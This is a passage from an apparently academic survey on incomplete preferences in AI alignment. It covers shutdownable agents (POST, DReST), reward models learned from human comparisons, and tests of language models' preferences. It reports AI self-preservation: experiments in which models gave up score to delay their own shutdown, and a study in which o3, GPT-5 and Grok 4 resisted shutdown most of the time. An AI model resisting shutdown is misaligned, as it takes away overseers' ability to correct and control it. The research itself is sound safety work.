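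Thornley's First Theorem doesn't assume completeness. It applies only to agents that prefer one of the two continuations, and it doesn't show how common such agents are. The Second Theorem does assume completeness, and it suggests that an agent that discriminates finely enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed. The Third Theorem adds that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later.

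With complete preferences, an agent can lack a preference only by being indifferent. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, compares indifference to a knife edge. Suppose the shop agent is indifferent between stopping tonight with a profit of $400 and stopping tomorrow with $700. If a customer places another $5 order for tomorrow, the agent prefers tomorrow and has a reason to protect itself from the button. If the order is for tonight instead, the agent has a reason to press the button. To keep the agent indifferent, a designer would have to keep the two continuations exactly balanced in every situation. A preferential gap doesn't need this balance because, as in the sweetening test, it can survive an improvement to either side.

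### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

A trajectory is the whole sequence of an agent's situations and actions until it shuts down. Thornley proposes training agents to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST. Such an agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. The shop agent would rather stop tonight with $400 than with $300, and would rather stop tomorrow with $900 than with $700. But it would have no preference between any way of stopping tonight and any way of stopping tomorrow.

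These gaps are much wider than Leah's gap between law and music, which a salary of a million dollars a year might close. No improvement, however large, makes a POST-agent prefer a trajectory of one length to a trajectory of another. If some improvement did, an agent with an ambitious enough plan for tomorrow would still resist shutdown tonight.

Thornley intends POST as a backup for developers, who would first try to train agents to do what people want and to be averse to resisting shutdown. Both aims depend on complicated human preferences. For example, an agent that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user counts as resisting, but one that avoids it by doing good work doesn't. POST depends instead on the length of a trajectory, which is much easier to check. It also allows almost any preferences between trajectories of the same length, so it could still work in an agent that only wants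 to make paperclips.

Thornley uses "preference" in a purely behavioural sense. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose randomly between them. This makes POST easy to train and measure, but also easy to satisfy, since an agent that chose the longer trajectory 99% of the time would count as having no preference.

Outside training, agents rarely choose a length for certain. They choose between lotteries that give some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. Thornley proves that POST, together with some further conditions, implies that an agent will maximize expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is, which he calls Neutrality+. Suppose the shop agent could pay $50 to have someone hide the button, which would cut the chance of a press from 50% to 10%. Its expected profit would rise from $700 to $890,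 but its profit would fall from $400 to $350 if it stopped tonight and from $1,000 to $950 if it kept running. A neutral agent refuses because paying leaves it worse off at each length.

Oddly, as Thornley acknowledges, the agent's preferences are complete in deployment, because Neutrality+ ranks all the options when each leaves some chance of every trajectory length. The gaps in its preferences are there to produce a ranking that gives no weight to staying switched on.

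### Discounting repeated lengths

Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, tends to produce agents that always choose the same length. If an agent can always tell what situation it is in, some policy without any randomness earns as much reward as any other policy. Thornley and his co-authors therefore give the agent a series of runs in environments that look identical, without letting it remember which lengths it chose before, and reduce the reward for repeating a length. The method is called DReST, for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". The reward for run number i is

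λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here c is the agent's score, m is the best possible score for the length it chose, k is the number of available lengths, and n is how many earlier runs had that length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1. Dividing by m prevents an agent from scoring higher just by running longer, since the best short trajectory and the best long one both get c/m = 1.

In a series of two runs with two available lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that always gets the best score for its chosen length earns 1 on the first run. On the second, it earns 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95, if it repeats the length, and 0.9^(−0.5), or about 1.05, if it doesn't. Alternating would therefore earn the most, but the agent can't remember which length it chose. If it chooses the shorter length with probability p on each run, it repeats itself with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is lowest when p is 50%. So its best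 policy is to pick either length with equal probability and then do as well as it can at that length.

Two measures track these behaviours. Write P(l) for the probability that the agent's trajectory has length l. Then

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l),

Usefulness = Σ P(l) × (expected score at length l) / (best expected score at length l),

where both sums run over the available lengths. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 for an even split, 0.81 for a 75–25 split, and 0 for an agent that always picks the same one. Usefulness is 1 if the agent always does as well as possible for the length it ends up with.

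### What the experiments found

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tried the method on simple agents in gridworlds, small boards where an agent moves from square to square. The agents learned to be both useful and neutral.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then trained neural networks to collect coins of different values in gridworlds. Each board also had a button that delayed shutdown by a set number of steps. They used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, for 100 million steps each, and compared DReST with an ordinary reward for coins. These are the average results on boards that the agents hadn't seen in training:

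| Algorithm and reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, ordinary | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

The ordinary agents did better on the training boards, but the DReST agents were more useful on the new boards, by 11% with PPO and 17% with A2C. Cullen and colleagues suspect that the randomness kept the DReST agents from overfitting to the training boards.

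*Towards shutdownable agents* also reports training a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, which appeared to be almost perfectly neutral, with a score of 0.966. But the order of the options later turned out to have partly driven some of the language-model results. A model that always picks the first option will look random if the order changes. The October 2026 update therefore reports new experiments with four larger models, which reasoned briefly before answering. In a typical training question, the model could shut down after 50,000 timesteps with an analysis that scored 5 or 3, or after 100,000 timesteps with one that scored 9 or 7. DReST rewarded choosing randomly between the options that scored 5 and 9.

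On 500 questions about new kinds of task, all the DReST models scored at least 0.99 for usefulness. Their neutrality ranged from 0.65 to 0.88, compared with at most 0.06 for models trained with an ordinary reward. These scores slightly understate how random the models were, because the researchers estimated neutrality from eight answers per question, and a model that chose each option with equal probability would average only about 0.90. Almost all of the randomness remained when the order of the options stayed fixed.

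A harder test measured whether the models would accept lower scores to avoid an early shutdown. In one question, a model summarizing a legal case would score 3 if it shut down early and 9 if it shut down late. It could spend time writing a script to manage its own running time, which would raise the chance of a late shutdown from 35% to 75% but lower both scores by 2. The expected score would rise from 5.1 to 5.5. A neutral agent would never write the script. After noticing that DReST had its largest effect when the expected gain was small, the researchers added a second set of questions with small gains. The table gives the share of answers in which the models accepted lower scores to influence shutdown.

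| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, DReST | Small gains, ordinary reward | Small gains, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

DReST lowered the share for every model, although none of the training questions involved lotteries. This partly supports Thornley's prediction that training for POST also makes agents more neutral about lotteries. But the effect falls far short of what the theory describes. On the main test, the DReST models still gave something up to influence shutdown in about two-thirds or more of their answers.

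DReST mostly didn't make the models erratic on the control questions, which had an obviously better answer, as it should have if it had simply made every choice more random. The models still influenced shutdown 95–100% of the time when doing so improved the score at one length and didn't lower it at the other. Randomness also can't explain why Qwen3-14B went from above 50% to below it on the questions with small gains. Gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 12B stayed well above 50% on those questions, so for them the evidence against randomness comes more from the control questions.

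### How an agent should respond to a request

Thorstad doubts that the First Theorem shows that shutdown is a serious problem. In the theorem, the agent compares continuing to run with stopping when nobody has asked it to stop. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but prefers to drop it once told to.

A request could change an agent's choice by giving it evidence about the outcomes. Suppose the shop agent values running on at 10 and stopping at 4. When its owner urgently asks it to stop, it might conclude that there is a 20% chance that running on would be a disaster, worth −100. Running on is now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12, so the agent prefers to stop. Every assumption of the theorem can still hold in this case. A request could also change the agent's choice because the agent cares about doing what people ask. The agent would then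 violate the sixth assumption, because it would see interfering with the button after a request as bad in itself.

Both replies require the agent to care about the right things. An agent that only wants paperclips would learn from the request that its owner is worried, but that might not give it a reason to stop. Thornley argues that it is hard to train agents to do what we want, or to be averse to interfering with the button. Thorstad answers that an agent can fall well short of perfect obedience without ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe, and gives the example of his dog, which has never tried to eat him although it often disobeys him.

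The evidence from language models is mixed. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked on maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply, so unclear instructions seem to account for much of the behaviour. But these models had little at stake beyond some maths problems, and the experiment doesn't show what an agent would do if shutdown meant giving up something it valued highly.

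### What neutrality costs

Thorstad's other objection is that neutrality makes agents worse at their work. He considers a gridworld where the agent is shut down after two steps, or after five if it presses a delay button. Suppose the board has two coins, and the agent can reach one in two steps or both in five.

| Policy | Coins collected | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Always take five steps | 2 | 1 |
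| Take two or five steps at random | ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5 | ½ × 1/1 + ½ × 2/2 = 1 |

Both policies have perfect usefulness because the measure compares the agent only with others that run for the same length of time. An ordinary agent would collect two coins every time. If the longer run offered 100 coins instead of two, an ordinary agent would collect 100 and a neutral one 50.5 on average. Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit. As a share of what the agent could have collected, though, the loss can't exceed half when there are two lengths, but it can with more.

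He compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail. That person's mistake is to ignore that not paying makes jail more likely. The neutral agent likewise ignores that pressing the button gives it more time.

Cullen and colleagues had already acknowledged that their measure differs from the ordinary idea of usefulness. The updated paper explains that expected score would match that idea better, but that an agent could do well on it only by preferring longer trajectories, which the researchers want to avoid. They also cite Thornley's argument that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense. In deployment, a neutral agent would act like someone who is certain that she can't affect when she will die, rather than pick a trajectory length at random. Such a person can still save money and make plans for next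 year. The researchers haven't yet tested this claim.

The reply removes much of the disadvantage in Thorstad's example, where the agent completely controls how long it runs, but not when staying switched on is part of the job. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, a neutral delivery robot has no reason to spend time recharging just to keep running. Developers would have to define shutdown to exclude such cases, or keep the robot charged themselves.

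### Whether the gaps would last

An agent with incomplete preferences might complete them to protect itself from money pumps. Thornley replies that the agent can protect itself by sticking to a plan instead. Even if Gustafsson is right that sticking to the plan is irrational, an engineer only needs an agent that can do it.

In their 2023 essay "Why Not Subagents?", John Wentworth and David Lorell give another reason to expect gaps in preferences to disappear. They model an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over any change. The members can gain by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes.

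Maria's children can serve as the committee. Suppose she holds the voucher for the lake, which is worth 2 to each child. A coin will decide whether the travel agent offers to swap it for the mountains, worth 4 to Eva and 1 to Leo, or for the beach, worth 1 to Eva and 4 to Leo. Without an agreement, Leo would veto the mountains and Eva would veto the beach, so the family would go to the lake. If the children agree beforehand to accept either offer, each can expect (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. Maria will then act as if she preferred both the mountains and the beach to the lake, which removes those gaps. After enough agreements of this kind, the family would act on a single utility function, such as the sum of the children's scores.

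Thornley notes that Wentworth and Lorell assume an agent keeps what it has when it lacks a preference, whereas his agents choose randomly. Choosing randomly doesn't remove the incentive to make a contract. If Maria accepted each offer half the time, each child could expect 2.25, which is still less than 2.5.

Petersen's limit on trammelling is a more relevant reply. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent's choice between classes of outcomes it can't compare can stay arbitrary. For a POST-agent that can rank all trajectories of the same length, each length is its own class, so planning ahead wouldn't lead it to settle on one length. However, the result excludes chance events, so it doesn't apply to the contract between Maria's children, which depends on a coin toss.

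With chance involved, even a neutral agent could have a reason to make such contracts. Suppose a coin determines the shop agent's situation:

| Coin | If it does nothing | If it switches |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Stops tonight with $300 | Stops tomorrow with $1,000 |
| Tails | Stops tomorrow with $500 | Stops tonight with $400 |

If the agent plans to switch in both cases, it still has an even chance of stopping tonight or tomorrow. The plan raises its profit from $300 to $400 if it stops tonight, and from $500 to $1,000 if it stops tomorrow, so a neutral agent prefers the plan to doing nothing. If it sticks to the plan, it will put off its shutdown whenever the coin lands heads. It still wouldn't accept a lower profit for both stopping times in order to run longer, so a contract can't turn it into an agent that gives up profit to survive in general. But a developer who sees it after the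 coin has landed heads may find it hard to distinguish from such an agent. The experiments with language models don't test for this behavior, because each question asks for a single choice.

Preferential gaps could also disappear when an agent creates other agents. According to a reply in the discussion of the updated paper, POST doesn't prevent an agent from creating them if that helps at every trajectory length, though exact copies would be neutral too. According to the same reply, a neutral agent wouldn't give up anything to hide its new agents just to avoid an early shutdown, so people would probably notice them.

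### Giving the shutdown instruction priority

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, use incomplete preferences differently, treating the human's preferences as incomplete. They model a robot that has to learn from a person's preferences what she wants, and argue that it must allow for options she can't compare. They rely on a strict order of priority to make the robot accept shutdown.

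Ordinary numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that none is infinitely larger than another. If obeying a shutdown instruction is worth 1,000 to a robot and each extra sale is worth 1, then 1,001 sales are worth more than obeying. Giving obedience a higher value only increases the number of sales needed to outweigh it. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one consideration to be infinitely more important than another. Benavoli and colleagues represent them with lexicographic utilities, which work like the order over the plane that has no ordinary utility function. If the robot scores each option first for obedience and then for sales, an option scored (1, 0) ranks above one scored (0, 1,000,000).

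The value of shutting down must also depend on the instruction. If the robot gets a fixed bonus for shutting down, whatever its owner says, it will shut down whenever the bonus exceeds the value of its work, even when she wants it to carry on. Benavoli and colleagues therefore make shutting down the better option when she says "shut down" and the worse one when she says "don't".

This addresses Thorstad's complaint about requests and avoids choosing lengths at random. But obedience alone doesn't meet Thornley's second requirement. A robot scores 1 for obeying either instruction, so the number of sales breaks the tie, and the robot has a reason to stop its owner from saying "shut down". The top priority would also have to cover interference with the instruction. Developers would also need to train the robot to have this priority reliably, which is close to the aversion to resisting shutdown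 for which Thornley's proposal is meant to be a backup. Benavoli and colleagues call the dependence on the instruction a simple idea that is hard to learn from preference data.

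## Reward functions learned from human comparisons

Most preference data for language models comes from raters who see two of a model's responses to the same request and choose the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give each response a score that predicts the raters' choices. The developer then trains the language model to write responses that get high scores. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces this use of preferences to revealed preference theory in economics. It adds that direct preference optimization, a newer method, needs no separate reward model but still learns from preference data.

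Developers ask people for comparisons because, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a person can't give a paragraph a meaningful numerical score but can reliably say which of two responses is better. Asking for a choice and asking for a number can also produce different answers. Cailloux and Destercke describe a study of two programmes for a polluted beach, one that cleans all of it for $750,000 a year and one that cleans part of it for $250,000. When 104 people chose directly, 48% picked the full clean-up. Another 170 people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 12% of their answers implied a preference for the full clean-up.

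### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of two responses, the probability that a rater chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

The predicted probability that a rater prefers one option to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%, and if the first option's reward is 2.2 higher, it is 90%. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) explains that training minimizes the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each choice the raters made. This penalty is 0.11 for a choice the model gave a probability of 90%, and 2.3 for a choice it gave 10%.

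The formula puts all responses on a single scale, so, like any single utility function, it assumes completeness. It also assumes more than ordinary transitivity, because the strengths of the first two preferences in a chain determine the strength of the third. If raters choose X over Y three times as often as the reverse, and likewise Y over Z, the formula implies that they choose X over Z nine times as often as Z over X.

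Suppose raters split evenly between two replies to someone who has lost her job, a consoling one (A) and a practical one (B). A+ is A with a clumsy sentence removed, and raters choose it over A 90% of the time. The even split gives A and B the same reward, and the 90% result makes the reward for A+ 2.2 higher than the reward for A. The formula therefore predicts that raters will choose A+ over B 90% of the time. But if each rater has a preferential gap between consolation and practical advice, removing one clumsy sentence may not be enough to make them prefer A+ to B, and they may still split evenly.

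If the developer never asks about A+ and B, nothing in the data will contradict the prediction. If she asks about all three pairs equally often and the raters do split evenly between A+ and B, no set of rewards fits the data exactly. The best fit puts B's reward halfway between those of A and A+. It predicts 76% for A+ over A, where the raters gave 90%, and 64% for both A+ over B and B over A, where they gave 50%.

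### Gaps and disagreements

An even split between A+ and B doesn't show that any rater has a gap in their preferences. The same split could arise if half of the raters strongly prefer consoling replies, the other half strongly prefer practical ones, and everyone chooses A+ over A 90% of the time.

| | Every rater has a gap | Two camps with complete preferences |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 50% | 50% |
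| A+ over A | 90% | 90% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 50% |
| The same rater, asked twice about A and B, answers the same way | 50% | Nearly 100% |

A developer who pools the answers sees only the first three rows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the standard model, in which each rater has a utility for every response, random noise affects each choice, and the developer fits one reward function to the average of everyone's choices. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) objects that a single reward can't always summarize the preferences of raters who differ.

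Only the last row distinguishes the two cases, so the developer needs repeated judgments from the same people. Even these may be inconclusive. A rater might remember her first answer and repeat it, which would hide a gap in her preferences. Or her preferences might be complete but change with her mood, favouring consolation on some days and advice on others, which would look like a gap.

Few datasets include repeated judgments. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines some from two datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, it compares 683 pairs of ratings that the same person gave to nearly identical exchanges, and 20% of the pairs differed by at least 15 points. One rater scored the reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests were. For requests with the same meaning but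 different wording, 29% of the pairs differed by more than 15 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues classify many such cases as "non-attitudes", answers from people who have no opinion but must answer. They put 25 of the 44 cases in this class where someone had given clearly different scores to exactly the same exchange. They chose these cases because they were inconsistent, so we can't infer from this how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. A non-attitude also differs from a gap like Leah's, since she has thought about her two careers for months. A person can also use a 100-point scale differently from one day to the next without changing her mind about which of two responses is better.

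Such errors did not average out over many raters in PluriHarms, although defenders of current practice say they do. They persisted because the less consistent raters also gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points on average. Removing those raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of the gap in ratings may be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

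### Which goals a reward function can express

Even a developer who knows exactly what she wants may be unable to express it as a reward. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single number received over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out which goals this is true of. They treat a goal as a preference order over lotteries whose outcomes are sequences of observations and actions. They also require the reward to be "Markov", meaning that at each step it depends only on the latest observation and action. Such a reward exists exactly when the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, including completeness, and a fifth axiom about time.

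The fifth axiom says that adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step. The utility of a step t followed by a history h is then

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is the factor. Suppose a robot's success is worth 10 and its failure 0, and a day's delay has a reward of −1 and a factor of 0.9. After the delay, success is worth 8 and failure −1, so the difference has shrunk from 10 to 9. Without the fifth axiom, the developer can still define a reward for each step as the change in utility that it brings. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far.

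*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) had already identified simple tasks that no Markov reward can express. One is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. In another, a robot goes through two rooms, presses a red or a green button in each, and must choose a different colour each time.

1. Suppose that red then green, and green then red, both earn the highest possible total.
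2. The reward in each room depends only on the button pressed there. So the totals for red–red and green–green add up to the same amount as the totals for red–green and green–red, which is twice the highest possible total.
3. Neither red–red nor green–green can earn more than the highest total, so both must earn exactly that.

Any reward that makes both correct sequences optimal therefore makes the wrong ones optimal too. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to the fifth axiom, because the better button in the second room depends on which one the robot pressed in the first. The problem disappears if the robot's observation in the second room includes the first button it pressed. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward function for a task in a finite environment, or shows that none exists.

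Extra memory doesn't help with a preferential gap, which violates the first axiom. Abel and colleagues let the designer leave some behaviours unranked, but the reward function only has to match the comparisons the designer lists. It still ranks the other pairs, as Aumann's one-way functions do. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can encode only goals that involve no incomparability.

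### Why behaviour doesn't fix a reward function

Suppose now that a person's goals do fit a single reward function. An observer may still be unable to find it, because people make mistakes and the observer has to decide which actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. Different pairs can produce the same behaviour. Here are three explanations of someone who always buys tea when she could have coffee:

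| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| Tea | She picks what she wants most |
| Coffee | She picks what she wants least |
| Neither | She buys tea whatever she wants |

Economists face a similar problem when the same choices fit different pairs of beliefs and preferences, as with Romeo. Here the three kinds of explanation would still fit even if the observer knew all the person's beliefs and watched her in every possible situation. Whatever she does, we can say that she wants to do exactly that, that she wants the opposite and always fails, or that she has no goals.

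Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several theories fit the same data, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour, and the three kinds above add very little to it. A sensible explanation, which credits her with ordinary goals and human biases, also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes, so it is probably longer. Reversing both the goals and the planner in the sensible explanation gives another of about the same length. The argument depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, a notion nobody has defined precisely, and they call some of these results only semi-formal.

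To infer what people want, an observer needs assumptions about their goals or reasoning that she can't get from their behaviour alone. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that raters choose the better response more often than the worse one. If we assumed instead that they tend to choose the worse one, the same data would fit equally well with the sign of every reward reversed. We rule that out because of what we already know about people. A more realistic worry is that hurried raters might favour confident answers without checking them. The model would then treat confidence as something they value.

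*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes the better assumption that people make sensible use of limited time and memory. A system that assumed this could give more weight to choices people had thought about for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas but thought them extremely difficult to put into practice.

### Alternatives to one scalar reward

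The smallest change would be to let raters answer "equally good" or "I can't say". Nielsen and Rigotti's participants used these two answers differently, and Ghafouri and colleagues report that survey results change dramatically when people may say they don't know. But the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't account for "I can't say". Counting it as half a vote for each response would treat a missing preference as indifference, and discarding it would lose the information that the preference was missing. Raters could also use the answer to skip hard comparisons. It might still leave many missing preferences undetected, since Nielsen and Rigotti's participants rarely used it but often reversed their stated preferences.

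Another approach is to learn a separate reward for each quality, such as kindness and usefulness. The consoling reply might score (4, 1) and the practical one (1, 4), like Maria's holidays, and the developer can leave them unranked. Bowling and colleagues cite a proof that such vector-valued rewards can express more tasks than a single reward, but always at the price of violating at least one of the five axioms. Take a taxi that has to earn as much as possible while keeping its expected safety score at zero or above:

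| Plan | Earnings | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 3 | −1 |
| Z | 0 | 1 |

The taxi must prefer X to Y, because Y is too dangerous. But an even chance of Y or Z averages 1.5 for earnings and an acceptable 0 for safety, so the taxi prefers it to an even chance of X or Z, which earns less. This reversal violates independence. It may be tolerable for a taxi company that cares about its average safety record, but less so for the passenger who gets plan Y. Vector-valued rewards also require more labels, and the developer still has to decide how the system should act when the qualities conflict.

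General preference models drop transitivity instead. They score each pair of responses, and the score of A against B is minus the score of B against A. Three responses arranged in a circle could each score 0.87 against the next, so raters would choose each over the next about 70% of the time. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that the Bradley–Terry model can't represent such a cycle. It can get at most two of the three preferences right. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) reports that when both kinds of model were trained from a small Gemma language model, the general one captured cyclic preferences. This result doesn't show how often cycles occur in ordinary ratings.

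A general preference model could fit the raters in the example exactly, with a score of 2.2 for A+ against A and zero for the other two pairs. But it would give the same scores whether the raters had gaps in their preferences, were split into two camps, or had intransitive indifference. It also makes training harder, since no response in a cycle is best and the developer needs another rule for what to train the language model to produce.

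Developers can also keep several reward functions. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes the original version of RLHF as training several reward models and asking raters about the pairs on which the models disagree most. These models disagree because they lack data, so they only resemble a multi-utility representation. If each model uses the Bradley–Terry formula and sees enough even splits between A and B, each will give A and B equal rewards, and incomparability between A and B will look like a tie. To preserve the incomparability, the developer would need to fit the functions to different considerations, which amounts to using a vector of rewards.

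*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) keeps the Bradley–Terry model, calling it a "necessary foundation" for estimating rewards, and improves the choice of pairs that raters see. When the number of ratings was nearly unlimited, a method that borrows from voting rules led to more stable rewards than picking pairs at random. Choosing better pairs may be enough for tasks with clear differences in quality, but it doesn't help with the two replies, because the Bradley–Terry model would fit badly even if the developer chose the pairs perfectly.

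### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should align AI systems with norms suited to the systems' roles, such as the norms of a good assistant, rather than with preferences. They think everyone with a stake in a system should help negotiate those norms.

A comparison records which reply a rater prefers, but not why. If raters prefer a consoling reply to one that gives advice, we don't know whether they value kindness or just dislike being told what to do, and these explanations lead to different predictions about other replies. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) argues that RLHF treats deep moral commitments and superficial preferences alike. Preferences also change, and a system that aims to satisfy them could do so by changing them.

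Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that RLHF already serves norms more than preferences. Raters usually judge how well a response follows instructions, or how harmless it is, rather than say which response they would like to receive. Their choices are then evidence about a standard, just as a diving judge's marks are evidence about the quality of a dive.

The proposal makes the most difference when someone faces a hard choice. If Leah asks an assistant whether to become a lawyer or a clarinettist, a system that maximizes a single reward may recommend whichever career scores slightly higher. On Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' account, a good assistant would help her find out more about both careers without claiming to know which is better.

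They accept that a single reward can work in narrow contexts, such as buying groceries or checking maths homework, where people are willing to trade values off against each other. But if an assistant has a different reward function for each context and adds up its rewards across contexts, it has a reason to steer users towards requests that are easy to satisfy. As a possible remedy, they extend Thornley's idea for shutdown, so that the assistant would have complete preferences within any fixed sequence of contexts but incomplete preferences between different sequences. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

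Much of the case for keeping preferences is practical. Developers need examples of good assistance to train on, and comparisons are a cheap way to collect them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't object to this, since they reject preferences only as the target of alignment. But judgments about norms come from the same raters and have the same faults. The person who scored the two reactor requests 100 and 0 was judging harm rather than saying what she wanted. To help a user, an assistant also has to learn what she prefers, and a developer who puts norms first may override reasonable wishes.

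People also disagree about norms, so somebody has to decide which ones count. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also rejects preferences as the target, but argues that negotiation is risky because people with harmful values would take part and the process could endorse those values. It proposes a fixed minimum standard that no preference can override, with room for different values above it. Somebody would still have to decide what that minimum is.

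Standards for a good assistant don't guarantee a complete ranking either. The consoling reply and the practical one might both meet every standard, which leaves open which one to send. A developer who trains the system with a single reward function still has to give each reply a number.

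## Testing language models for consistent preferences

Developers train language models on people's comparisons, and researchers also ask the trained models to compare options. They offer a model two options, repeat the question with the options swapped or the wording changed, and check whether the answers fit a single preference order.

Early tests copied experiments on people. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) gave GPT 25 budget decisions in each of several domains and scored them with Afriat's efficiency index, as Choi and colleagues had done with Dutch participants. That model is long out of date, but *Revealed Rationality* still proposes using the index to evaluate models without a list of correct answers. Most later studies use forced choices, which can also cover outcomes that have no price.

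### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed the model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments, they asked each question ten times and in both orders. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so they asked about only some of them, mainly pairs where the model's earlier answers suggested no strong preference.

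They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which resembles the Bradley–Terry model but gives each outcome a variance σ² as well as an average utility μ:

P(X over Y) = Φ((μ(X) − μ(Y)) / √(σ²(X) + σ²(Y))).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose X 84% of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better, and these models also valued lotteries closer to their expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the implied values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

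### What the completeness and transitivity scores measure

Mazeika and colleagues define completeness in the usual way, which allows for indifference. But they measure it by how confidently a model chooses, on average, across different versions of a question. An agent indifferent between all outcomes would have complete preferences but get the lowest possible score. An agent with many preferential gaps could get the highest score by always choosing whichever outcome came first alphabetically. The researchers call their measure a proxy, and what it measures is decisiveness. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses "completeness" differently, to mean the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on the menu.

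Forced choices can't test whether a model's preferences are complete, just as they can't for people, but cycles in those choices are more informative. For the largest models, three randomly chosen outcomes had a less than 1% chance of forming a cycle, compared with 25% for a model that answered at random.

However, a model with many gaps could also produce few cycles. Suppose it had gaps in 10% of pairs, scattered at random, and picked at random in those pairs. About 2.7% of triples would contain two gaps and one strict preference, and a quarter of those would produce a cycle, as Maria's picks did. Including the few triples with three gaps, about 0.7% of all triples would produce a cycle.

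### Answers that depend on the order of the options

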